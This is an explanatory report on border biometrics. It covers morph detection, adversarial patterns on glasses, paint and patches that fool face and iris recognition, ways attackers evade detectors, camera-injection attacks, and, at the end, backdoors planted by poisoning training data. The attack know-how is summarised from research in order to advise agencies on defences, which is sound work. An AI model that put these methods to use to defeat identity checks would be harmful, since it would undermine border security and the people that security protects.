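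secunet, a German supplier of e-gates, advertises that its differential detector caught 82% of manually made, high-quality morphs in NIST's evaluation at about 1% false alarms, and 94% at about 4%. For every 100 morphs, the looser setting would miss 6 instead of 18, and it would send four times as many honest travellers to an officer. The company chose which category to advertise, so its 82% does not show that its product is better than the one in Ngan's example. NIST's public summary table uses a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and a buyer should not compare miss rates from that table with figures measured at 1%.

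Ngan considers the best detectors close to useful in operation. She suggests running them in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would cause no queues and would begin to show how common morphs are. At a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly all flagged travellers will be honest if morphs are rare. Ricardo Neisse of Frontex has argued that detectors whose error rates look too high may still help border guards who combine the results with other signs of risk, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks*. His argument is reasonable for a detector that advises an officer but weak for one that decides alone. Repeated crossings will not make up for such a detector's misses, because a morph that has passed it once will probably pass again.

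Some differential methods try to recover the second face. If a passport photograph M is an equal blend of the traveller A and another person B, then

M = (A + B) / 2, so B = 2M − A

The program aligns the two pictures and applies this subtraction at every point. Where the passport photograph has a brightness of 120 and the live picture has a brightness of 100, the recovered face has a brightness of 140. If the passport photograph is genuine, the recovered face is still the traveller's and matches the live picture. If it is a morph, somebody else's face begins to appear.

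An honest traveller's pictures also differ, for instance in lighting, and the subtraction doubles that difference. A point that is 10 units brighter in the passport than in the live picture comes out 20 units brighter than in the live picture. Small errors in aligning the eyes and mouth also distort the result, and real morphs are seldom exact averages. SFDemorpher, which Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente has worked on, instead uses a trained network to reconstruct the other person in the morph. If such reconstructions become good enough, they would give investigators a face to search for as well as an alarm. NIST has added a separate track to its evaluation to test them.

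*Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes a method that blends the passport photograph with the live picture and uses the size of the resulting change in the similarity score to separate morphs from genuine photographs. The method does not need a clean reconstruction.

### Using several frames at the gate

Many e-gates record a stream of pictures. This can help an attacker, because the gate may open if a single frame matches, but it also gives a detector more evidence. In *V-MAD*, Borghi, Franco and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra frames improve detection, using 60 volunteers at real e-gates in two airports and four laboratories. They made 1,142 morphs with 12 blending algorithms, ran three differential detectors on every frame and averaged the scores for each sequence.

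The table gives equal error rates, except in its last column. The third column shows what a system could achieve if it could always pick the most reliable frame.

| Detector | Single pictures | Average of all frames | Best frame every time | Honest travellers flagged when the average misses 1% of morphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of the live face | 15.0% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 43.2% |
| Classifier using templates | 22.1% | 13.6% | 1.6% | 52.0% |
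| Classifier using templates and blending marks | 39.2% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 90.4% |

Averaging over frames helped all three detectors, but the exact gain is uncertain because the first two columns count attempts differently. One bad frame, with the head tilted or half the face in shadow, can make a genuine passport look suspicious, but the other frames outweigh it. Giving sharper frames more weight brought only a small further improvement.

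As the last column shows, a gate set to catch 99% of these morphs would have sent at least 43% of honest travellers to an officer. The video test had only 125 genuine sequences, so each one accounts for 0.8 percentage points, but no plausible correction would make that rate acceptable.

*Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition for video detectors that researchers from Bologna helped organise. The competition drew 24 valid submissions. Nicolò Di Domenico called the results promising at the EAB workshop and said the field still needs larger collections of video. Operators can start keeping more than the single best frame before these detectors mature, since a future detector can analyse old crossings only if the frames still exist.

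### A high score that is lower than usual

Agencies without a morph detector already have some evidence of morphing in their comparison scores. In the invented example above, an honest traveller scores 0.70 and either user of the morph scores about 0.50. Both scores clear the threshold, so the gate accepts both, but 0.50 is unusually low for a genuine match.

Ageing, injury, surgery, poor light and a blurred live picture also lower genuine scores. An honest traveller with a nine-year-old passport might score 0.50, so an examiner cannot tell from the score alone why it is low. The age of the photograph helps, because a score of 0.50 is much more unusual for a recently issued passport. A second, better live picture can rule out poor light or blur as the cause, but not ageing. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to establish the normal range of scores from their own travellers and cameras, because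 the same score may be ordinary at one site and suspicious at another.

Passport offices can also look for reduced scores by searching each application photograph against those of past applicants. Many already have the software, which they use to stop one person from obtaining passports in two names. The pattern of results depends on the application and on who is in the database.

| Application | Genuine photograph | Morph |
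|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The applicant's earlier pictures, with very high scores | The applicant, the other person or both, with high but reduced scores |
| First passport | Nobody, or strangers with very low scores | The other person, if enrolled, with a high but reduced score |

High scores for two different people are the strongest sign of blending, because ageing would not normally make an applicant resemble a second person in the database. But relatives can cause the same result, and the search may find only one of the two people if the other is a foreigner. In the Slovenian cases, a search of Slovenian records would probably have found only the Slovenian, and the office would have had to notice that her new photograph matched her less well than it should.

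At renewal, the office can also use differential detection before it issues a new passport, by comparing the new photograph with earlier ones. This works only if an earlier photograph is trustworthy. If the last passport also contained a morph of the same two people, the new photograph would look consistent with the old one.

### Photographing applicants under supervision

All these methods are meant to detect a morph after someone has submitted it. If an office takes the applicant's photograph itself, with an employee present, an attacker has no opportunity to submit one. Ngan calls this the most effective defence. NIST's guidance describes unattended photo booths and secure phone apps as less trustworthy. A booth must have PAD, for instance, because otherwise an applicant could hold a tablet displaying a morph up to the camera.

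Germany has gone further than most countries by accepting only digital photographs for identity documents since 1 May 2025, under a law of December 2020. A transition period for printed photographs ended on 31 July. Applicants can have the picture taken at the office or by a photographer. According to tuenews' *Passport photos now only digital* (2026), the photographer sends the picture over a secure connection and gives the customer only a code, which the office uses to retrieve it.

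By autumn 2025 the state printing company had installed its PointID capture devices at about 5,500 locations. Each records a one-second video of up to 30 images, selects the best and checks for presentation attacks. Only about half of the photographs in August 2025 came from devices on site, and the rest came from digital cameras, scans or online services. The German information security office certified the PointID systems on 18 February 2026, after they were already in use, according to a government reply in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament.

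A secure connection prevents the applicant from altering the picture on its way to the office, but a dishonest photographer could still send a morph. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend that agencies train and vet the photographers whose pictures they accept. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, overstates the protection when it says that the required digital transmission ensures that no morphs end up in official documents.

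DIHK has a commercial reason to defend photographers, who have paid for new equipment and now compete with the state's devices. It puts the cost of about 10,000 devices for 6,000 municipalities at 171 million euros, or 17,100 euros per device. Citizens pay six euros per photograph, so even if the whole fee went towards the devices, it would take 28.5 million photographs to recover their cost. Members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, complained in May 2026 that it was unclear who would pay for maintenance.

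Elsewhere the change is patchier. Denmark has used self-service terminals and smartphone software for enrolment, and one supplier of capture kiosks reports customers and projects in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia. Many countries still let applicants bring or upload their own photographs. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025), which presents the EU project's recommendations for the Dutch interior ministry, urges governments to phase out printed photographs, supervise digital capture and avoid enrolment by phone until it is secure. It also recommends recording several biometrics. Fingerprints taken in person are useful if they are checked at the border, because the second traveller cannot match them.

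Prevention works slowly because it does not affect passports already in circulation. If a country issues ten-year passports at a steady rate, a rule that took effect in May 2025 will cover only about 16% of its valid passports by December 2026. A morph accepted just before the change could remain usable until 2035. Border agencies also check passports from countries that have made no such change, and they cannot require those countries to buy cameras.

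For the next decade, supervised photography is the better investment for a passport office, and differential detection is the only realistic choice for an e-gate. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries with supervised enrolment, which would reduce false alarms. But the exemption should depend on the date of issue as well as the country, and on whether all of that country's offices had actually stopped accepting outside pictures by then. A German passport issued in 2024, for example, predates the new rule and still needs the check.

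## Detecting patterns computed to mislead the recognition model

Unlike a morph, an adversarial perturbation can mislead the recognition model without resembling anybody, because the attacker has computed how the model will respond. It may be a faint change to an image file or a bold design on a pair of glasses. An impostor uses it to make their image match someone else's record more closely, and a concealer uses it to make their image match their own record less closely.

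### How tiny changes add up

Imagine a very simple model that looks at 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by one grey level in 255, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. All 10,000 changes then push the score in the same direction:

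10,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 0.39

Nobody would notice a change of one grey level, but it raises a stranger's score from 0.10 to 0.49, which is a match if the threshold is 0.40. The opposite changes lower a genuine score from 0.70 to 0.31, which is no longer a match.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the effects of its individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. Their total is typically √10,000 × 0.01/255, or about 0.004, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A matcher can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against a much fainter computed pattern.

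In general, the attacker adds a change δ to an image x and keeps the change to each pixel within a limit ε:

Impostor: make s(x + δ, target's record) as high as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Concealer: make s(x + δ, own record) as low as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

In the simple model, the comparison score s can shift by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. More pixels therefore give the attacker more influence, even if the limit per pixel stays the same.

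*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this argument to explain why neural networks are vulnerable. The argument is an incomplete account of real networks, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave less like a simple weighted sum in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The example shows how small changes add up, but measuring how far they will move a particular matcher's score requires testing that matcher.

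### From an image file to a worn pattern

A digital file can preserve a change of one grey level, but a change that small is lost when a pattern is worn on a face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the first well-known study of worn patterns, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues deceived a face recognition model every time by changing the pixels over the face by an average of 1.7 grey levels. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 levels, about thirteen times the size of that change.

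Faint perturbations are a risk mainly where an attacker can supply a file, for example by uploading a passport photograph or by feeding an image into the system in place of the camera's. A pattern that the attacker wears has to be much stronger and keep working as the light changes and the wearer moves. It usually covers only part of the face, and an officer may be able to see it.

Attacks are easiest when the attacker knows every detail of the model. An attacker without those details may be able to send the system pictures and study the scores it returns. Otherwise, the attacker has to compute the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the agency's matcher.

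### Tests on people

Sharif and colleagues tested a wearable version of their attack by putting printed patterns on spectacle frames. Three of the researchers wore them indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera, and avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the pictures. Each also tried to impersonate two people, with success rates from 16% to 100%. When the team required a minimum confidence to accept a match, two of the six impersonations failed completely, and the other four worked in 48% to 100% of pictures.

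These conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the models completely, and the models only had to choose among 10 or 143 known people. At an e-gate, by contrast, a stranger may have only one chance in 100,000 of matching the passport photo.

Later researchers tried to make the attacks less conspicuous. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, designed the eyeglass frames with a neural network trained on real eyeglasses, so that they would look more ordinary. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack with infrared light that bystanders cannot see. The camera has to record the light for the attack to work, so an officer might still notice it on the screen.

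*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) reports tests on 50 pairs of attacker and target, in which volunteers wore printed three-dimensional pieces on their faces. The attack impersonated targets on two commercial recognition services, a phone and an access-control system, and it often passed commercial PAD too. Of the worn attacks, this is the most worrying for e-gates, although the pieces are almost partial masks, and an officer could look for them as such.

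In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues tested a forehead patch on ten people who walked towards a camera. They had computed the patch using only the scores from ArcFace, a widely used open model. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older model not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99%.

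The attack worked better on FaceNet, which it wasn't designed for, but FaceNet performs badly when anything is on the forehead. In the team's digital tests, a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet in 16% to 24% of comparisons and ArcFace in only about 2%. FaceNet's failures are therefore weak evidence of how well the patch would transfer to a stronger matcher.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with face paint, using 1,120 photographs of 20 people and ten open models. The table shows how often some of the models recognised two photographs as the same person.

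| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Most effective computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first version | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, second version | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern reduced recognition much more than random paint did, but five of the ten models still recognised people more than 90% of the time. Simulations had greatly exaggerated the effect. The same pattern had cut average recognition to 26% on computer-generated pictures of painted faces.

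The photographs were sharp and well lit, which made the attack harder. Some participants found that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use stricter thresholds. If so, a modest drop in the score could also be enough to hide someone from a large watchlist with a strict threshold.

### How well attacks carry over to commercial systems

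Agencies rarely publish which matcher they use, which gives them some protection. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid face recognition, describes getting an attack to transfer to an unknown commercial system as a central difficulty when the attacker cannot query that system.

A small difference between systems can make an attack fail. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the recognition model the same and changed only the software that finds and crops the face. In the worst case for the attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Attackers can prepare for several kinds of cropping at once, which improved transfer between systems by up to 27% in the same study.

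Secrecy is worth less if the agency's supplier also sells its matcher to the public. Several research teams have tested Amazon's face comparison service, and all of the following results come from digital images:

- *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports impersonation in up to 63.5% of attempts at a similarity threshold of 99 out of 100, where an earlier method had managed at most 0.6%. People would not necessarily see a likeness in the computed faces, because the attack targets the model's measure of similarity.
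- *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) looked at photographs altered to conceal their subjects. The alterations worked in at most 74% of cases. No pair of strangers scored above 10, so an operator would have had a lot of room to lower the threshold and recover some of the missed matches.
- *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) tested computed faces meant to match many people at once. With 5 to 30 tries, they raised an impostor's chances by a factor of between 1.75 and 9.5 at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Thirty tries would normally succeed about 0.03% of the time, so even the largest increase leaves the chance below 0.3%.

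The most realistic test, described in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), took place on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The testers registered computed pictures that looked like other people but matched the testers' own faces, then passed the apps' live face checks and received verification badges. As with a morph, the false image was the stored reference, so the testers did not have to wear a pattern in front of the camera. A passport office that accepts uploaded photographs is vulnerable to the same attack, which it can prevent by photographing applicants under supervision.

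### Computed changes to iris images

Adversarial changes to an image can fool iris recognition even though iris codes come from fixed filters rather than a trained network. In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate the filters of OSIRIS, an open iris recognition program, and used that network to compute the changes. They tested 3,040 images from 231 people. Given enough rounds of adjustment, both concealment and impersonation succeeded every time at a Hamming distance threshold of 0.32.

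The researchers call these examples "physical" in their conclusion, but they never printed them or showed them to a camera. They made the changes after the software had found the iris and unrolled it into a rectangular strip, which is even further from a real eye than altering a photograph. An attacker at a border would need access to the system's internal data, or a way to reproduce the pattern on an eye. The results show a weakness in the calculation, but not that a traveller could exploit it with a contact lens.

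Digital changes to an image can also defeat the software that looks for patterned lenses. In *On the Robustness of Iris Presentation Attack Detectors* (2025), Sneh and Agarwal used such changes to raise one detector's equal error rate from 7.8% to 58.4%, which is worse than guessing. But ordinary blur raised it to about 38%, so much of the detector's weakness did not depend on a clever attack. Another detector's error rate fell from 5.2% to zero on the same altered images. An operator can check for this fragility by adding blur to some stored images and rerunning the detector.

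### Ways to detect a computed pattern

Each detection method relies on an assumption about the pattern, and an attacker who knows the method can try to break that assumption.

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores before and after smoothing or compression | The pattern consists of fine detail | The pattern is coarse, as worn patterns usually are |
| Compare two unrelated matchers | The pattern affects one matcher more than the other | It transfers to both |
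| Compare frames | The pattern works only at some angles or in some light | It works throughout the recording |
| Filter iris images by level of detail | The attack disturbs some levels much more than others | The attacker spreads the change or allows for the filter |
| Use PAD to find the worn object | The object looks unlike skin or ordinary clothing | It looks like ordinary glasses, or PAD has never seen its type |
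| Ask travellers to remove accessories | The pattern is on something removable | It is painted or stuck on the face, or is in the file |

Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If a perturbation alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by one grey level, averaging over a square of nine pixels reduces it to a ninth of a level. The face changes much less. A genuine pair of pictures might score 0.70 before smoothing and 0.68 afterwards, while an attacker's file might drop from 0.49 to 0.15. If the attacker is trying to avoid a match, the score should rise instead, so the detector has to flag a large change in either direction. Compression works similarly because it discards fine detail.

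Smoothing is a sensible test for uploaded photographs but much less useful at an e-gate, since a pattern strong enough to survive being printed and photographed will probably survive smoothing too.

A second matcher is more promising against worn patterns. In the face-paint test, an agency running the first FaceNet model beside IResNet100 would often have seen one reject a painted face that the other recognised. With the forehead patch, ArcFace and FaceNet must both have failed in at least 55% of the indoor frames, so comparing them would have missed the patch in most of them. An agency could also run one matcher behind two different face-finding programs, since Croft and colleagues found that changing the face-finding program could by itself stop many digital attacks.

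The rule for combining two matchers depends on the type of attacker. An e-gate should require both matchers to accept the traveller, although this will also turn away more honest people. A watchlist search should send a traveller to an officer if either matcher finds a match, although this could roughly double the number of false matches.

Video gives an agency several chances to catch a pattern that works only some of the time. A patch that hides the wearer's identity in 70% of frames, roughly the forehead patch's success rate against ArcFace, would work in all of ten frames only 2.8% of the time if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real figure would be higher, but one good match among many failures is still worth an officer's attention.

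A gate that opens on any single matching frame is more vulnerable to impostors. A pattern that works in 16% of frames would open such a gate about 83% of the time if the camera captured ten independent frames. If the gate required at least six of the ten frames to match, the chance would fall to about 0.2%.

*Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition* (Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that divides each iris image into 16 bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail in different directions. Networks trained on clean irises reconstruct each band, and the program discards the bands that change most in reconstruction. If the remaining image no longer matches the same person, the program reports an attack.

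The best version succeeded against 78% to 84% of examples from three standard attacks and was right on about 98% of clean images. But the 84% result came from discarding five bands, and the other two came from discarding six. An operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack to expect, and with five bands discarded, success against the other two attacks fell to about 60%. If the errors on clean images were all false alarms, the Emirates' 7,405 daily searches would produce about 140 of them. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the filter.

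PAD can instead flag a printed object without analyzing how its pattern affects the matcher. *Face De-Identification* notes that PAD limits the usefulness of flat accessories, but the 2023 tests on commercial products showed that PAD is less reliable against three-dimensional ones. Many products in the American PAD evaluation described earlier failed to detect even ordinary protective face masks, so an agency should test its own PAD with patterned glasses and patches before relying on it.

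Removing accessories is the simplest measure and requires no knowledge of the model. If a traveller's score jumps when she takes off her glasses, an officer has a reason to examine them, although reflections or thick frames could also explain the jump. The delay is modest. If 30% of travellers at a gate wore glasses and each needed five extra seconds, a gate that normally handles 240 people an hour would handle about 218. This measure doesn't work in walk-through lanes unless cameras can pick out the people who need to stop.

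### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that detectors' published success rates could be misleading. They defeated all ten detection methods they tested, which came from seven recent papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then designed attacks to deceive the recognition model and the detector together.

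One method used a second neural network to detect altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When attacks were designed to evade the detector, all of them succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion to the images. On small colour photographs, the detector did poorly even without such evasion, wrongly flagging 40% of genuine pictures when set to catch 70% of attacks.

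Blurring had a similar weakness. It undid 80% of the faintest attacks when the attacker had not expected it. But blurring is a calculation done before the image reaches the model, so the attacker can include it when computing the pattern. Carlini and Wagner did this and did not have to distort the image any further.

The most resistant method switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. At first it caught 95% of attacks on the colour photographs. To defeat it, attackers had to make changes about five times as large, which people still could not see. The randomness helped because the attacker had to find one pattern that worked on many slightly different networks, which is nearly as hard as attacking an unknown model.

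These tests used tiny digital pictures, and the attackers could adjust every pixel. A traveller in patterned glasses has much less control. Buyers still can't use a detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the detector to predict how it will perform once attackers know about it.

Excellent results were reported for AmI, a detector for face recognition, but other researchers later defeated it. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) repeated the test and found that AmI missed the strong attack at its default setting but caught it after retuning. That is a weak defence of AmI, because an operator would have to choose the right setting before the attack, and an attacker could then adapt to it.

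Newer detectors have done better against attackers who adapt, but the results vary widely. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a recognition model and its detector together handled about 93% of adaptive attacks correctly at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that attackers still bypassed its detector 53.8% of the time, down from 99.8% when the developers had not trained it against adaptive attacks. Both teams used small pictures of everyday objects, not faces, and each designed the attacks on its own detector. Given how the ten earlier methods fared, an agency should wait until outsiders have tried to break the 93% system before relying on it.

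Agencies can also watch for an attacker's preparations. Someone who refines a pattern by trial and error may submit thousands of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a system that recognises such series, and reports that an adaptive attacker could escape it only by adding a lot of visible noise. This could help protect a website where people upload passport photographs. But some attacks need few attempts. Sharif and colleagues deceived the commercial service Face++ with an average of between 25 and 134 queries per target. An attacker can also practise on a purchased copy of a matcher, where the agency can't see the attempts. Agencies should in any case avoid showing applicants their comparison scores, because an attacker could use them to check whether each change helped.

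### How seriously checkpoints should take the threat

Researchers carried out the attacks in these studies on open models, phones, cloud services, dating apps and an access-control system. The attacks demonstrate a technical weakness, but none took place at a border, and the studies document no case at a checkpoint.

One view is that the threat is remote. A traveller at an e-gate faces a fixed camera in controlled light, with officers nearby, and usually doesn't know which matcher the gate uses. Most impostors would find it simpler to use a morph, a lookalike's passport or a mask. People trying to avoid recognition also have easy alternatives. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face usually gives stronger anonymity than their paint, which they present as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

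The opposing view is that the lack of known cases proves little, because operators do not look for attacks and their usual records would not reveal them. If five attacks took place and the agency had a 2% chance of noticing each one, it would miss all five about 90% of the time. If it had a 50% chance of noticing each, it would miss all five only 3% of the time, and the lack of known cases would be much more reassuring.

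The second view is right about the missing evidence, but that is no reason to think attacks are common. The first view is convincing for impostors at a staffed e-gate, who need a precise result from an unfamiliar system while an officer may be watching. It is weaker for concealers in a walk-through lane, where nobody asks them to remove anything and they need only a large drop in the match score. Online photograph uploads are the most exposed of the three, because even very faint digital patterns can reach the matcher intact.

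On this evidence, an agency does not need to buy a specialised perturbation detector. It would do better to have travellers remove accessories where they already stop, to keep several frames from each crossing, and to run a second matcher on a sample of stored images. These measures also help against disguises and poor pictures, so the money is not wasted if computed patterns turn out to be rare.

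## Checking that the image came from the camera and that the software is unaltered

The detectors described so far are designed on the assumption that the checkpoint's camera has just taken the picture. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's picture with another before it reaches the recognition software, so no print, screen or mask appears in front of the lens.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for traces of such objects, and an injected picture need not contain any. A genuine recording of the passport holder shows living skin, a head of the right shape and perhaps a pulse. PAD software would accept a good recording about as often as it accepts honest travellers, or 99% of the time if its false-alarm rate is 1%. Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, argued in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good PAD gives attackers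 a reason to bypass the camera, because the best systems easily recognise a screen.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft international standard, points out that the established PAD standards cover only attacks at the camera, so a perfect PAD score is no evidence that a system resists injection.

The draft distinguishes a false image from the method used to get it into the system, and each needs its own defence. Software that detects deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered videos of a person, will not stop an injected recording of a real face, and somebody can still hold a deepfake up to the camera on a tablet when injection is blocked.

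### A traveller's phone and a guarded gate

When people enrol from home, the camera belongs to the person the agency is checking. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) holds some immigration interviews online. In 2024 it warned that common video platforms let a participant substitute a virtual camera (a program that other software treats as a real camera) without the others noticing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

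Remote attackers can also retry easily. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An agency can limit attempts per application and per device, and look for groups of applications that share a device or an image background.

A traveller at an e-gate would have to open the cabinet in front of an officer to reach the camera's cable. The greater risk comes from people with legitimate access, such as maintenance technicians, network administrators and the supplier's support staff, and from anyone who has stolen their passwords. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) warned that border systems resist presentation attacks fairly well but that their growing reliance on data links could expose them to injection (Biometric Update, *EAB previews biometric injection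 attack detection standardization developments*).

An impostor still has to walk through the gate, and the false image has to reach the system while he is standing there. That normally takes an accomplice or earlier access to the network, so such attacks should be much rarer than attacks on phones. But a single stolen maintenance account might expose every gate at an airport to attack.

### Checks on where the picture came from

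The best protection for a gate is a camera that signs its own pictures. The server first sends the camera a random number for this crossing. The camera computes a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint of the data, and signs it with a secret key held in a protected chip:

signature = Sign(key, hash(image, time, camera number, random number))

The server recomputes the hash from the data it received and checks the signature with the camera's public key. If somebody has changed even one pixel, the hashes differ and the check fails. An old signed picture also fails, because it carries an earlier random number.

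The camera itself must sign each picture, because a gate that signs pictures on its main computer would also sign an injected one. Cropping or compressing a picture after signing breaks the signature, so the gate must keep the original or have the camera compress it before signing. The camera will also sign a picture of a mask, so the gate still needs presentation attack detection (PAD).

The EAB's experts consider it feasible for a camera's built-in software to sign images, but they think this is unlikely to become compulsory soon because many consumer cameras have no such protection. An agency that buys its own gates can require signing in the contract without waiting for a rule.

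For travellers' phones, the nearest equivalent is device attestation. A protected chip in the phone signs a statement about the device and its operating system, and the agency's server checks the statement before accepting any picture. This exposes many altered phones, but an attacker may find a flaw in a phone that passes. Some honest applicants have phones that cannot provide the statement. If they made up 3% of 10,000 applicants, 300 people would need an in-person appointment.

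Software can also look for signs of a virtual camera, such as frames that arrive at unnaturally regular intervals or a picture that lacks the noise of a real sensor. The server can also have the phone raise its camera's exposure at an unpredictable moment and check that the video brightens as it should. These checks are weaker than a signature because attackers who know about them can imitate the timing, noise and exposure response of a real camera.

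Detectors of synthetic faces examine the image itself, much as single-image morph detectors do, and they too may fail on output from unfamiliar software.

A gate, unlike a phone, can compare its picture with one from an independent camera. If an impostor stood at the gate while the system received a picture of the passport holder, a ceiling camera on a separate network would show the impostor, and the two faces would not match. An attacker would have to control both networks to defeat the comparison. Differential morph detection relies on the same kind of comparison.

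An agency without the equipment to compare every crossing can check a random sample. With a 2% sample, it would have a 2% chance of catching an attacker who crossed once, but a 64% chance of detecting a method used in 50 crossings. These figures assume that the second camera captures faces clearly enough for a reliable comparison.

### The state of the standards

Europe has the only working specification for testing injection detection. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), known as CEN/TS 18099, received provisional approval in October 2024 for an initial three years, and a 2026 edition is on sale. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires evidence of injection testing in TS 119 461, its standard for remote identity checks.

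Testers under CEN/TS 18099 give each attack a weight based on factors such as the time and expertise it takes. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a laboratory that sells these tests, quotes one of the laboratory's experts, who believes that Level 2 covers weights up to 39 and Level 3 up to 49. An attack's weight can fall as tools improve. If an attack's weight fell from 45 to 35 over two years, a product certified at Level 2 before the change could still hold its certificate without having been tested against that attack. Buyers should check the date of the test as well as the level.

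The laboratory also credits a product if another part of the system blocks the attack. This is reasonable because an operator cares whether the attack fails, not which component stopped it. But the result then applies only to the whole system as tested, so an agency that replaces one part can no longer rely on it.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO gave the work to a joint group of security and biometrics specialists after a vote that closed in December 2024. The laboratory expects publication in 2027, though ISO/IEC still lists the document as a working draft. A separate standard for testing deepfake detectors, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an earlier stage.

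CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms and attacks at other points in the system, so a laboratory following it would not test the signing scheme described above. ISO/IEC 19792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the general standard for evaluating biometric security, leaves out requirements for databases and communication channels. A supplier could therefore satisfy both documents without anyone having checked whether an insider can edit the watchlist, so the border agency has to commission an ordinary information-security audit to check this.

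DHS has widened its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the test series that produced the PAD results for phones. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the tests would now explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. Newsroom America listed the 2026 tracks as document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. The second round uses harder data, and DHS plans to name the products in its results from the third round, according to Singal (2026) in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. These tests all concern remote checks, and a good score for recognising deepfakes would not show that a product can detect a virtual camera or a tampered cable.

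Methods for measuring real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention are unfinished. Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026) advertised a full-time post at NIST for a researcher to work on this measurement.

### Triggers planted during training

An image from the right camera can still produce a wrong result if somebody has tampered with the recognition model. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish evasion, which misleads a finished model, from poisoning, which corrupts the data the model learns from. Adversarial perturbations are a form of evasion. Poisoning can leave a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the model. The model learns to associate a certain mark or object with one identity, and it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

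Ordinary accuracy tests miss a trigger because their pictures do not contain it. Even if the trigger object appeared by chance on one face in 100,000, a test with 10,000 faces would have less than a 10% chance of including it. If the test did include it, the testers would see a single false match and probably count it as a normal error.

An attacker may need few pictures to plant a trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned samples. Developers who collect millions of faces from the internet cannot inspect each one.

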